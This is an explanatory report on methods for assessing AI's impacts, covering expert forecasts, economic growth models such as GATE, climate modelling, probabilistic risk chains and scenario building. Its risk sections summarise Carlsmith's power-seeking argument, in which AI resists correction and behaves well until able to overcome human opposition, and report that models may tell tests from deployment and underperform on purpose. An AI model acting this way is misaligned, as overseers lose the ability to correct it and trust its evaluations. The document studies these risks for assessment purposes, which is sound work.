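If individual forecasts are typically off by 20 years and their errors are unrelated, the average of 100 experts' forecasts is off by about 2 years. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average is off by about 14 years, and asking 10,000 experts would barely reduce the error.

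AI experts seem to share errors, which can easily happen when they read the same papers and use the same models. Their pooled date for high-level machine intelligence moved by only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then by 13 years in the survey after ChatGPT appeared. In 2023, researchers expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, but it took less than three. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that LEAP's forecasters have also tended to be too cautious about benchmark scores.

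Agreement is better evidence when people reach it from different starting points. LEAP's superforecasters, who are skilled in forecasting rather than AI, put AGI at 2047, close to the experts' 2050. This is somewhat reassuring, but both groups follow the same news about AI.

In LEAP, differences between experts account for about half of the total variation in the forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the rest, so an assessor who knew which expert to trust would still face much of the uncertainty.

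### What to ask experts for

Some questions put to experts are about values. The participants in the Delphi study largely agreed that governments and the developers of general-purpose AI should bear most of the responsibility for addressing its risks. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that disagreements about responsibility come mostly from differences in values. The experts' agreement shows what this group thinks is fair, but it gives others no strong reason to agree.

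Questions of fact are easier to answer if assessors split them into parts and put each part to people with the relevant knowledge. Suppose they want to know whether AI surveillance could keep a particular regime in power for another 50 years. AI researchers might give an 80 percent chance that AI will be able to monitor the whole population by 2040. Political scientists might give a 25 percent chance that the regime would use it this way if it could, and historians a 10 percent chance that doing so would keep the regime in power that long. Multiplying these invented numbers gives a 2 percent chance that all three things happen. If a new model made such monitoring possible tomorrow, the assessors would need to change only the first number, which would raise the result to 2.5 percent.

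The historians' estimate would be the weakest, because nobody has observed a state with such tools over 50 years, and asking more historians would not supply that evidence. Their reasons would be more useful than their percentage. If they expected the regime to fall because its security services would eventually split, a later panel could check whether those services still relied on people who might change sides. Somebody would have to keep the panel going for that long, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a project planned for three years.

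## Modelling the path from AI progress to the economy

Assessors can multiply experts' estimates together when each step follows from the one before. AI's economic effects are harder to handle because better AI raises output, and a richer world can spend more on AI. An integrated assessment model represents such feedback loops with equations that link processes from different disciplines, in this case AI development and economic growth. A computer calculates one year's results and uses them as the starting point for the next. Climate economists developed the approach. In the DICE model, which William Nordhaus built in the early 1990s, production causes emissions, emissions cause warming, and warming reduces production.

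Other economists use much simpler methods and get very different results. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), a table of published estimates, lists a European Central Bank study's estimate that AI will add 0.29 percent a year to productivity over the next decade. It also lists Epoch AI's estimate that the world economy might grow 30 percent a year once AI can do most work. These figures measure different things, but a gap this large must also reflect different assumptions about how AI affects the economy.

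### How GATE works

Epoch AI built the GATE model to simulate the world economy as AI takes over human work. Its three modules cover AI development, automation and the wider economy (*GATE*, 2025).

The AI development module turns investment into effective compute, which is the amount of computing available for AI, adjusted for improvements in software. The adjustment matters because the raw computing needed to reach a given level of performance roughly halves every 9 to 16 months. In simplified form, the change over a year is:

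change in C = g × C − d × C + I × H × S

- C is the stock of effective compute.
- g is the yearly growth rate of software efficiency.
- d is the share of hardware lost each year to failure and obsolescence (30 percent by default).
- I is spending on new hardware, minus the extra cost of expanding production quickly.
- H is the number of operations a year that one dollar of new hardware can perform.
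- S is software efficiency compared with the start of the simulation.

Better software improves every chip already in use, whereas better hardware improves only new chips. Suppose the stock of computing power is 100 units, software efficiency grows by 50 percent, 30 units are lost, and new hardware adds 80 units. The stock then rises to 100 + 50 − 30 + 80 = 200. Research spending improves both hardware (H) and software (S), but with diminishing returns and only up to physical limits.

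The automation module converts effective compute into the share of work tasks that AI can do:

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log X − log X₀) / (log X₁ − log X₀)

- f is the share of tasks that AI can do, and f₀ is that share at the start.
- X is the effective compute used to train the largest model, adjusted upwards because a model can do more when it runs for longer.
- X₀ is the amount at which the share begins to rise.
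- X₁ is the amount at which AI can do every task.

According to Epoch AI's documentation, the model's default value for X₁ is 10^36.5 operations, and X₀ is about a million times smaller. Each tenfold increase in X therefore automates about another sixth of the tasks that only people could do at the start.

The economic module counts "digital workers". If matching one human bookkeeper takes a certain amount of computing, ten times that amount provides ten digital bookkeepers. Output then depends on labour and capital. This version leaves out land and assumes that every automated task has the same number of workers:

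Y = A × E^(1 − α) × K^α

E = [f × a^ρ + (1 − f) × b^ρ]^(1/ρ)

- Y is world output, and K is capital such as buildings and machines.
- A is general productivity, which the model holds constant.
- α is the strength of capital's effect on output (0.35 by default).
- E is effective labour, which combines people and AI.
- a is the number of workers, human and digital, on each automated task.
- b is the number of people on each remaining task.
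- ρ measures how easily one task can replace another (−0.65 by default).

A negative ρ means tasks depend on one another. A restaurant with unlimited waiters still needs cooks, so extra waiters soon stop adding much. Economists call the resulting drag on growth the Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who studied how activities with slow productivity growth take up a rising share of spending.

The formula for E implies a limit on how much AI can add before it can do every task. The table shows this limit for an economy that starts with no automation and then gets an unlimited number of digital workers for the tasks AI can do. Each figure is the number of times larger effective labour could become.

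| Share of tasks automated | Default ρ, displaced workers move to other tasks | Default ρ, displaced workers do not move | Strongest bottleneck allowed (ρ = −5), workers move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 5.8 | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 345 | 35 | 16 |

The last tasks to be automated matter most. Raising the share of tasks automated from 50 to 90 percent raises the limit about 60-fold in the default case, and automating all of them removes it. Whether displaced workers can do the remaining jobs also matters a great deal.

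Finally, the model divides output among five uses:

Y = consumption + AI hardware + hardware research + software research + other capital

An imaginary planner chooses the division that gives the average household the most wellbeing over time, discounting future wellbeing by 5 percent a year. By default, the planner knows in advance that AI will eventually do every task. The amount spent on AI hardware and research feeds back into the first equation.

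### What GATE predicts

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that, with the default settings, world output could grow by more than 20 percent a year when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent a year, which the paper defines as explosive, requires AI that can do about 50 to 70 percent of tasks. The world economy now grows by about 3 percent a year and takes over 20 years to double. With 30 percent annual growth, it would double in less than three years.

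Potlogea and Ho then added three obstacles. They reduced the returns to research, because companies capture only part of the benefits of their discoveries. They assumed that investors saw a 50 percent chance that AI would never do more than 30 percent of tasks. They also prevented displaced workers from changing tasks. With all three obstacles, growth was 12 percent when AI could do 40 percent of tasks, and it became explosive only around full automation.

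The argument for explosive growth does not depend on GATE. Economists normally assume that investment cannot quickly expand the workforce, so a firm that keeps buying machines for the same workers gains less from each additional machine. If AI could do all the work, investment could double the number of workers along with the machines, which would roughly double output and pay for the next doubling. Growth could then be very fast even without new discoveries. If the larger AI workforce also produced new ideas, growth could keep accelerating.

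This reasoning is sound if AI can do nearly all work and nothing else essential is scarce. Both conditions are hard to meet. GATE assumes that AI without a body can replace people in every task, although replacing a plumber would require a robot. Its default settings also leave out land and natural resources, which investment cannot expand in the same way. Users can add a fixed resource to see how much it slows growth.

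The model's default results for the near future are not credible. It predicts 23 percent growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely. It also puts optimal AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, or 24 percent of world output. Assuming weaker research returns and uncertain investors lowers this only to about 15 percent. Stargate, the OpenAI data-centre project that was among the largest announced, involved commitments of $500 billion.

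Potlogea and Ho take this mismatch as some evidence that the world is investing too little in AI. They also list other explanations, including future regulation, taxes and the unknown cost of robots. It seems more likely that the model leaves out an obstacle than that investors are overlooking trillions of dollars in profit. That obstacle could also slow growth later in the simulation, so the long-run results are somewhat doubtful too.

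### Adding up savings task by task

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu used a formula that fits on one line:

productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving

This follows from Hulten's theorem. If bookkeeping makes up 10 percent of an economy's costs and AI makes it 20 percent cheaper, the whole economy can produce the same goods for 2 percent less. The calculation is accurate for small changes but less accurate for large ones, which also alter prices and what people buy.

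Acemoglu's estimate began with research suggesting that AI could affect 19.9 percent of tasks in the American economy. He assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23 percent of those within ten years. Experiments suggested an average saving in labour costs of 27 percent, and labour made up about 57 percent of the total cost:

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.007

The gain was therefore about 0.7 percent over the decade, or 0.07 percent a year. Acemoglu thought even this could be too high, because the experiments had mostly covered tasks that were easy for AI.

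These numbers are dated, since the experiments used early chatbots and the 23 percent came from a study of computer vision. But the structure of the calculation matters more than the age of its inputs. Even if AI did the affected work for free, the gain could not exceed 0.199 × 0.23 × 0.57, or 2.6 percent. A much larger gain would require AI to affect more tasks or to have an effect that the formula leaves out.

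*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) updates the calculation using experiments with consultants, data analysts and managers. It projects that better models will raise productivity in affected tasks by an average of 175.1 percent over the decade. Multiplying this by 19.9 percent of tasks and 57 percent of costs gives a gain of about 20 percent. But the formula requires a cost saving, and a worker who produces 175 percent more per hour needs 64 percent less time for the same work. Using 64 percent, the gain is about 7 percent, or less than 2 percent if firms again used AI for only 23 percent of the affected tasks.

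OECD economists made the method more detailed by estimating each industry separately and forecasting how many firms will use AI. In *Miracle or Myth*, they first estimated that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to total factor productivity (output relative to all the labour and capital used). They later extended the work to the G7 economies.

For the second estimate, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues assume in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies* that AI improves performance in a typical affected task by 30 percent. In industries such as finance and software, AI can help with 50 to 80 percent of tasks, compared with about 10 to 30 percent in farming, mining and construction. To project adoption, they use the historical spread of electricity for a slow scenario, computers and the internet for a medium one, and mobile phones for a fast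 one. If AI helped with 60 percent of an industry's tasks and half of its firms used it, the industry's productivity would rise by 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 9 percent, over the decade.

The result is an extra 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points of labour productivity growth a year for the United States and the United Kingdom, and 0.2 to 0.8 for Italy and Japan, which have fewer of the industries where AI helps most. At the top estimate, workers would be about 14 percent more productive after ten years, a gain similar to that from computers and the internet during the American boom of the 1990s. More recently, *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) estimates a gain of up to 0.9 percentage points a year for American total factor productivity.

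The OECD estimates are several times higher than Acemoglu's, mostly because the OECD assumes AI will affect more work. The assumed saving per task is almost the same (30 percent for the OECD and 27 percent for Acemoglu). Data on how many firms use AI in their main activities, and for which tasks, would therefore help settle the disagreement much more than better experiments on how quickly people write reports with AI.

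### Why the methods disagree

GATE allows the share of automated tasks to rise to 100 percent, and its growth figures depend mainly on this. Acemoglu's formula takes the share as given for ten years. The two methods conflict about the near future, because growth takes off within five years in GATE's default run. Without that early takeoff, they could describe different periods, with small gains while AI does a modest part of the work and large gains when it can do most of it. So far, AI's small effect on total employment and the mixed evidence on productivity fit the task-based estimates better.

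The methods also treat substitution between tasks differently. Acemoglu's formula adds up separate savings, so a slow task does not reduce the gain from a fast one, whereas in GATE it does. The OECD's economists also test for this drag from slow tasks, and find that it stays small if buyers readily switch to the products that AI makes cheaper, or if workers and capital move freely between industries. If neither happens, a hospital might process its paperwork almost for free and still have to wait for nurses. Potlogea and Ho conclude that critics exaggerate the drag, since growth took off in their model even with stronger bottlenecks. But their most pessimistic run still assumes that AI can eventually do everything, which removes the bottlenecks.

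Neither method includes new kinds of work, such as the web design jobs that came with the internet, and this probably biases them in opposite directions. Valuable new tasks would add to the gains that Acemoglu counted. In GATE, new tasks that only people could do would delay full automation and the fastest growth that comes with it.

The greatest disagreement is about research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's effect on the whole economy but sets aside the most important ways AI could affect it. Faster science is an obvious candidate, because a single discovery can raise productivity everywhere. GATE includes research on AI hardware and software but not on medicines, materials or anything else. It omits other research partly because including it would often make growth accelerate without limit, which the model could not handle.

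AI might speed up research less than its skill at individual steps suggests. Suppose a new drug needs two years of design and eight years of trials. AI that designed it instantly would cut the total time by only a fifth. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts two recent models. Charles Jones finds that slow steps, or "weak links", could prevent growth from accelerating, while Davidson and colleagues find that runaway growth is possible despite bottlenecks if automation advances quickly enough. Which is right depends partly on how fast AI takes over the slow steps. Assessors could learn more about this by recording how long trials and approvals take than by counting the molecules AI proposes.

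### Extending a model to the climate

GATE and the task-based estimates stop at economic output. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) extends the analysis to the climate by adding AI to the 2023 version of DICE. In this model, AI speeds up productivity growth and lets machines do more of the work. Data centres and the extra output that AI makes possible both add emissions. But AI also helps the rest of the economy emit less for each unit of capital, and reduces the damage from warming by improving forecasts and other forms of protection.

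They ran the model for two possible futures. In one, AI resembles earlier information technology, and income per person grows by about 2.1 percent a year. In the other, it resembles an industrial revolution, and growth reaches 4.1 percent by 2100. Without AI, growth would fall to 1.8 percent by then. The results below assume that governments do little to cut emissions.

| Result with weak climate policy | Without AI | AI like information technology | AI like an industrial revolution |
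|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions in 2100 (billion tonnes of CO₂) | 61.8 | 76.2 | 111.1 |
| Extra warming by 2100 | – | 0.1°C | 0.8°C |
| Share of AI's economic gains lost to climate costs | – | about one-fifth | about one-quarter |

A carbon tax set at the best level would reduce the lost share to 3.6 percent in the first AI future and 1.1 percent in the second. It would also raise the best level of AI investment, because limiting climate damage makes AI more profitable in the long run. Studying only the electricity use of data centres would not reveal this effect. It is the most useful finding for a ministry because it contradicts the natural assumption that governments must choose between AI and the climate.

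Ye and colleagues varied five inputs and found that the results were most sensitive to how steeply warming reduces output. The discount rate also strongly affected the best carbon tax, while uncertainty about AI's own emissions hardly changed it. A more basic uncertainty, which the model cannot resolve, is which of the two AI futures will happen. The researchers took the growth rates from economic studies and a comparison with past industrial revolutions, then adjusted the model to reproduce them.

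The published range of warming also understates the uncertainty, because it comes from 2,000 runs that varied only three inputs, all about AI's emissions and its ability to reduce damage. The 0.8°C figure assumes that climate policy stays weak throughout a century of extraordinary growth, with a carbon price that starts at $6 a tonne in 2020 and rises by 2.5 percent a year to about $43 in 2100. A much richer world might well choose to pay for cleaner energy.

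### What the models leave out

GATE assigns all consumption to one average household. If AI doubled the world's income and the richest 1 percent received the entire gain, the model's result would be the same as if everyone's income had doubled. GATE also has no wages, prices or interest rates, so it cannot show what happens to people who live on their earnings. The climate model also leaves out how income is divided.

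These models also leave out politics. A single benevolent planner directs all investment, so companies do not race one another or hold back their best systems, and no government uses AI against its opponents. The models also cannot represent a society losing its shared sources of information, or people's values changing. Politics, shared information and values are three of the five areas in which Clarke and Whittlestone expected lasting effects. An economy that grew by 10 percent a year under a permanent dictatorship would therefore score highly in GATE.

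Adding a few outputs would not fully solve this problem, because politics also affects growth. Courts might forbid AI judges, voters might tax data centres heavily, or a war might destroy chip factories. GATE's users can simulate some policies by limiting the size of training runs or taxing hardware, but they must decide themselves when a government would act.

*GATE* acknowledges further limits. The model leaves out shortages of training data. It treats all software progress as one quantity, although an algorithm that reduces the computing needed for existing tasks differs from one that makes new tasks possible. It ranks tasks only by how much computing they need and does not separate physical work from office work. Displaced workers either move to other tasks at once or never move, with no retraining or job search. Some of these simplifications make growth look too fast, but the omission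 of general scientific progress probably makes it look too slow, so simply lowering the growth estimate would not correct it.

### Precise results from uncertain inputs

In 2013 the economist Robert Pindyck argued that climate models of this kind were close to useless for policy. Their builders had to choose important inputs, such as the discount rate and the damage from warming, with little evidence, and the precise results gave a false impression of knowledge. He also thought the models were no help in judging the chance of a catastrophe, which he considered most important.

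The objection applies at least as strongly to GATE. Its estimate of the computing needed for full automation comes from a 2020 report that used the human brain and evolution as guides, and plausible values range from 10^33 to 10^41 operations, a factor of 100 million. Epoch AI says it has only weak evidence about when automation begins to rise. The parameter ρ describes how easily one task can replace another, but its default comes from estimates of how easily firms can replace labour with capital. Yet changing ρ from −0.65 to −5 reduces the limit at 90 percent automation from 345 to 16.

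In its launch announcement for *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI advises against reading the model's results as precise predictions and hopes that stating the assumptions openly will make the debate more transparent. This is a good reply as far as it goes, because anyone who says that AI will transform the economy also has to assume something about bottlenecks, and critics cannot inspect an assumption that nobody has written down. Anyone who doubts GATE can change ρ and check whether its conclusion still holds.

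However, users can only change the settings that the designers provide, so they cannot add new occupations or an election. Potlogea and Ho worry that to keep adding bottlenecks would amount to forcing the model to give a desired answer, but leaving them out is also a modelling choice. Assessors should therefore compare models that different teams have built on different principles, using the same starting data. Climate researchers already do this with shared scenarios. The teams should also publish some near-term predictions so that others can check them against events.

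Until such comparisons exist, GATE is more useful for identifying the conditions for rapid growth than for predicting when it will happen. An assessor can use it to work out what growth above 30 percent would require, then look for evidence that AI is taking over physical work, displaced workers are finding other jobs, and chip production can expand fast enough.

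## Estimating the risk of severe or irreversible outcomes

No AI catastrophe has happened, so researchers cannot check estimates of the risk against past cases, the way economists can check a growth model against decades of data on output and wages.

The absence of an AI catastrophe so far is weak evidence of safety. People have used general-purpose chatbots widely for about four years. Even if the chance of a catastrophe had been 50 percent in each of those years, the world would have had about a 6 percent chance of avoiding one. The record also covers AI much weaker than the systems that people worry about most. Waiting for a longer record is a poor plan when nobody could undo the outcome, as with human extinction or the lock-in of a dictatorship.

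Aviation has a milder version of this problem. Under American guidance, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft. No manufacturer can run a test that long, so engineers estimate how often each part fails and calculate how often the failures would combine to bring down the aircraft. This approach, called probabilistic risk assessment, became prominent in the Apollo space programme and is now standard in nuclear power.

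### Multiplying along a pathway

Suppose assessors want to know the chance that AI will cause a national blackout lasting more than a month in the next ten years. They have to define the harm this precisely because a one-day blackout would be far more likely. They then trace pathways to it, working either forwards from what the AI can do or backwards from the blackout. As in the earlier example of AI surveillance, they estimate the chance of each step if all the earlier ones have happened (its conditional probability) and multiply the results. The numbers in this example are invented.

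| Step (invented numbers) | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid operators let AI agents act without human approval | 35% | 50% | 70% |
| If so, the agents make an error that shuts down most of the grid | 14% | 20% | 30% |
| If so, engineers need more than a month to restore power | 7% | 10% | 15% |
| **Month-long blackout by this pathway** | **0.3%** | **1%** | **3.2%** |

No estimate is more than 50 percent above or 30 percent below the central one, but the highest result is about nine times the lowest. Adding steps to the chain would usually widen this gap.

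The low and high columns show the result if the assessors are wrong in the same direction at every step. If their errors are unrelated, some will cancel out. Assessors can allow for this with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value from each step's range, multiplies the values and repeats this thousands of times. With unrelated errors, most results in this example would fall between about 0.5 and 2 percent. But someone who trusts engineers too much may do so at every step, so the wider range is safer to report.

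### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known chain of this kind for AI is in Carlsmith's (2021) *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* A system with almost any long-term goal could pursue it more effectively with more money, computing power and influence. If its goals conflicted with people's, it might therefore try to gain power over them. It might also plan ways to stop people from correcting the problem, which makes the risk different from hazards such as nuclear contamination that are merely hard to clean up.

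Carlsmith estimated the chance that all six of these premises would be true by 2070:

1. Developers can affordably build AI that makes plans, understands how power works, and outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science and persuasion.
2. They have strong incentives to build and deploy it.
3. Making such AI reliably safe is much harder than making a version that looks good enough to deploy but would seek power in some situations.
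4. Some deployed systems do seek power, causing more than $1 trillion of damage in total.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. The result is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith estimated the probability of each of six premises on the assumption that the earlier ones were true, and the product was about 5 percent. By May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10 percent. Small increases in each probability can produce a change of that size. If all six were 61 percent, for example, raising each to 68 percent would raise the product from about 5 percent to about 10. Carlsmith says the numbers should be "held very lightly".

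Carlsmith's chain of premises is more useful for locating disagreements. A critic can say which premise is wrong, and other researchers can collect evidence on it. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) collected evidence on a closely related set of claims.

The fifth premise, for example, depends heavily on how societies respond to frightening incidents. Carlsmith expects that such incidents could lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements, much as nuclear accidents led some countries to cut back on nuclear power. These corrections could fail if AI advanced too quickly, if careful developers lost out to careless ones, or if AI systems behaved well until they were strong enough to overcome human opposition.

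### Covering more hazards in more detail

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, offer a way to search for many dangers, where Carlsmith examined one. They point out that engineers cannot divide a modern AI model into parts with known failure rates, as they can an aircraft, and that a model may fail in ways nobody listed. Their assessors therefore work through a catalogue of a system's capabilities, its knowledge, what it can access and which parts of society it could affect. They look for harm both from mistakes and from dangerous things the AI does competently.

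Assessors break each scenario into steps. In a simple case of misuse, the calculation is:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm occurs, if they do)

They then place the result in one of nine likelihood bands, from odds between 1:1 and 1:10 down to less than one in a trillion, and rate the harm on a six-level scale that ends in global catastrophe. Broad bands suit such uncertain estimates better than a precise figure like 3.2 percent.

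When team members disagree, they compare their reasons, and the final assessment uses the highest estimate that remains. It also reports the worst scenario in each category instead of an average. This makes it harder to overlook a serious danger. But larger teams will tend to report higher risks simply because they have more estimates. The results are more useful as warnings than as inputs to cost-benefit calculations. Wisakanto and colleagues also acknowledge that teams may get different results. Their tool was an early spreadsheet version that was just entering user testing.

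The nonprofit SaferAI covers fewer hazards in more depth. The method that Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, developed there estimates harm from misuse as follows:

yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

If, to use invented numbers again, 100 criminal groups each made five attempts a year, with a 4 percent chance of success and $1 million of damage per success, the expected yearly harm would be $20 million. If AI raised all four factors by half, it would be about $101 million. A test that measured only whether AI makes attacks more likely to succeed would miss most of that increase.

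The researchers first estimate the harm without AI, using records of past incidents. They then ask experts how each factor would change if AI could reliably solve benchmark problems up to a given difficulty. The experts' answers link benchmark scores to risk, so the researchers can update the risk estimate whenever a new model's scores come out. The link stops being informative once the benchmark is saturated.

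As a check on the first stage, a security expert reviewed 12 probabilities, three of them secretly falsified, and objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one reviewer judging attacks without AI, for which records exist. It does not show that experts can predict what AI will change.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. The AI of the time raised the estimated harm in seven of them. Nine security experts made estimates for one of the risk models, and they disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Human experts are too scarce to do this for every risk model, so the researchers also had language models play the part of experts. The language models gave similar probabilities but often smaller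 increases in the quantities, and their estimates expressed less uncertainty than the humans' did. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures to make decisions for now. People also disagree about whether governments should ever base policy on such probabilities.

### Missing routes and linked steps

A common objection is that a chain covers only one route to the harm. In the earlier example, a blackout could also follow from an AI-assisted attack or from faulty software in power stations. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one of them leads to the harm is:

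1 − (1 − P₁) × (1 − P₂) × … × (1 − Pₙ)

Ten independent routes to catastrophe with a 1 percent chance each would give a 9.6 percent chance of at least one occurring. Carlsmith's 5 percent estimate likewise covers only one kind of catastrophe that AI could cause.

Assessors can add more routes and include a "leak" term for those they have not thought of. But the size of the leak is a guess, and Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity. A catalogue like Wisakanto and colleagues' should reduce the number of missing routes, though nobody can tell how many would remain. The total from a chain is therefore better read as the risk from the routes examined.

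Multiplication allows for dependence between the steps if each probability is conditional on the earlier ones, which answers critics' further objection that it treats the steps as independent. Suppose engineers would fail to restore power within a month after 10 percent of ordinary grid failures. If the AI caused the failure and engineers also rely on it to restart the grid, the figure might be 40 percent. It would then be a mistake to use the 10 percent from records of ordinary failures. Using 40 percent raises the central estimate for the blackout from 1 percent to 4 percent.

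People may make this mistake even when they understand the rule. Carlsmith notes a worry that people find it hard to imagine how their views would change if the earlier premises were true. Someone who thinks AI is unlikely to cause $1 trillion of damage should imagine a world in which it has, and ask what the damage would imply about people's ability to control AI.

Some causes affect many steps or routes at once. Assessors can represent these with a Bayesian network, a diagram of events in which arrows show how one changes the probability of another. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) also describes copulas, formulas for quantities that tend to rise and fall together. SaferAI's cyberattack models use a simple network that leaves out some of these links, such as a higher chance of success attracting more attackers.

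The most worrying shared cause is that AI may perform worse in tests than in use. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real deployment, which could hide dangerous abilities. If a model did poorly on purpose, every estimate based on its scores would be too low. SaferAI's researchers expect this possibility would outweigh every other uncertainty in their models, but they have not yet included it.

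### Harm that builds up slowly

All these methods need an event whose probability someone can estimate. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a danger that may not involve such an event. Governments depend on people to pay taxes and serve as officials and soldiers, and firms depend on them as workers and customers, which gives these institutions a reason to serve people's interests. That reason weakens as AI takes over these roles. Each institution has to keep automating because one that keeps people in charge may lose to a faster rival. Humanity could lose control of its future this way without any AI system rebelling.

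Suppose taxes on workers' pay provide half of a government's revenue, and that share falls by one percentage point a year. After 40 years the share is 10 percent, though no single year brought a disaster. The fall may be harmless if citizens keep other forms of influence, such as free elections. The danger comes from feedback, since a government that needs its citizens less may listen to them less, and may then do less to limit the automation that reduced its need for them. Murray and colleagues' networks cannot represent this loop, because their arrows never lead back to an earlier event and each model covers a single year. Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method works for diffuse effects such as labour market disruption.

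*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes "decisive" risk, in which powerful AI causes an abrupt catastrophe, from "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes a collapse. In a hypothetical example of accumulative risk, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of pre-2025 jobs, fake content has made rational public debate almost impossible, and surveillance has eroded trust. A cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents, after which markets crash, riots spread, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

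An assessor who studied only the cyberattack would probably assume that today's institutions would still be there to repair the damage. Accumulative risk can therefore make the estimates in an ordinary chain too low, and it is also hard to put into a chain of its own.

The claim that the harm would be irreversible is the weak point. To the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. But most economies recovered from the pandemic within a few years, so it is evidence that a crisis can spread quickly, not that recovery is impossible. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of both accounts of slow decline, notes that they assume uninterrupted technical progress while people gradually lose power. People might react before they lose it, though a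 slow decline would produce fewer of the alarming incidents that Carlsmith expects to prompt corrections.

Kasirzadeh proposes simulating how the harms interact over time and having separate bodies monitor different sectors and share signs of strain. Such a simulation could include feedback, as GATE does for the economy. Its builders would still need to know how much trust or employment a society can lose and still recover, and no one has measured that. Until someone does, assessors can track the separate harms and check whether they are starting to reinforce one another, but they have little basis for estimating the probability of collapse.

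### Whether anyone can estimate loss of control

Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. In 2024, researchers had no agreed method for estimating how likely this was. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) found limited research on the risk and called its likelihood "highly contentious". According to the first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), some experts considered loss of control implausible and others considered it likely.

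In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues still find the evidence insufficient. They point to a lack of detailed threat modelling (working out how the harm would come about) and of uncertainty estimation, two of the main parts of a probabilistic risk assessment. SaferAI's method does not yet fill this gap, because its developers have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. Cyberattacks also happen without AI, so the researchers have a baseline for them, but no such baseline exists for loss of control over AI.

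The risk of "loss of control" is hard to estimate partly because the term covers different events. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) uses it both for AI that actively undermines human control and for people passively giving up control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no adequate basis for a common, usable definition in AI research or in other safety-critical industries. Yet a California law now counts loss of control among the critical incidents that leading developers should identify and report, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists it as a risk to assess and reduce. Two companies could therefore both follow the code and publish probabilities for different events.

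Assessors could start with a narrower event, such as a developer being unable to shut down a deployed system for a week. They could estimate its probability from a chain of steps leading to it, and use records of shorter failures to check the early steps. If people give up control gradually, assessors would need to measure a trend instead, such as the change in the share of a government's decisions that officials could still make without AI.

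## Building scenarios

Assessors can use scenarios when they have little basis for a probability, as with a slow collapse of society. They can describe what the decline might look like, what else would have to be true at the time, and which early signs would distinguish it from a harmless change.

*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) traces the method's popularity to the oil company Shell. In the early 1970s, Shell's planners described several possible futures for the oil market, including one in which producer countries restricted supply and one in which growth continued without a crisis. When an embargo came in 1973, the company's leaders had already considered such a disruption.

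A good scenario could happen, does not contradict itself, bears on a decision and challenges what its readers expect. It does not have to be likely. The scenarios in a set should differ in kind, not just in degree. Planners hope that building scenarios will keep people from fixating on the most familiar future, but Abdelwahed and colleagues describe the evidence for this as mixed.

### From a question to a set of stories

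Scenario builders begin with a question and a date, such as how AI might change the world by 2030. They then list the factors that could affect the answer. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, started with 25 factors, each of which could change major decisions about policy or investment.

The builders select the critical uncertainties from this list, meaning the factors that are both highly important and highly uncertain. The Centre kept nine factors and dropped those that were mainly causes or results of the others. For example, the Centre dropped public backlash because backlash mattered mostly through its effects on AI development and treaties, and job losses because they depended largely on how autonomous AI became. Dropping such factors avoids counting the same development twice, but it can remove the outcome an assessor wants to study. The UK Government Office for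 Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) instead treats job displacement as a separate uncertainty, because an earlier set had mixed up how widely people use AI with how it affects their work.

Selecting factors mechanically can miss the most important ones. *Exploring the Societal and Economic Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (Costa and Aparicio, 2025) used software to sort academic papers into topics, then rated each topic for impact and uncertainty. It classed digital education, renewable energy and financial markets as "critical". The question of who controls AI was not among the topics, because the software could find only what researchers already wrote about most.

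The builders next give each critical uncertainty two or more possible values. The Centre used yes or no, defined so that people could later check which applied. For example, there is a "clear front-runner" if one developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors. Nine yes-or-no factors can combine in 512 ways, so the builders remove the combinations that make no sense, group similar ones and write a narrative for each group.

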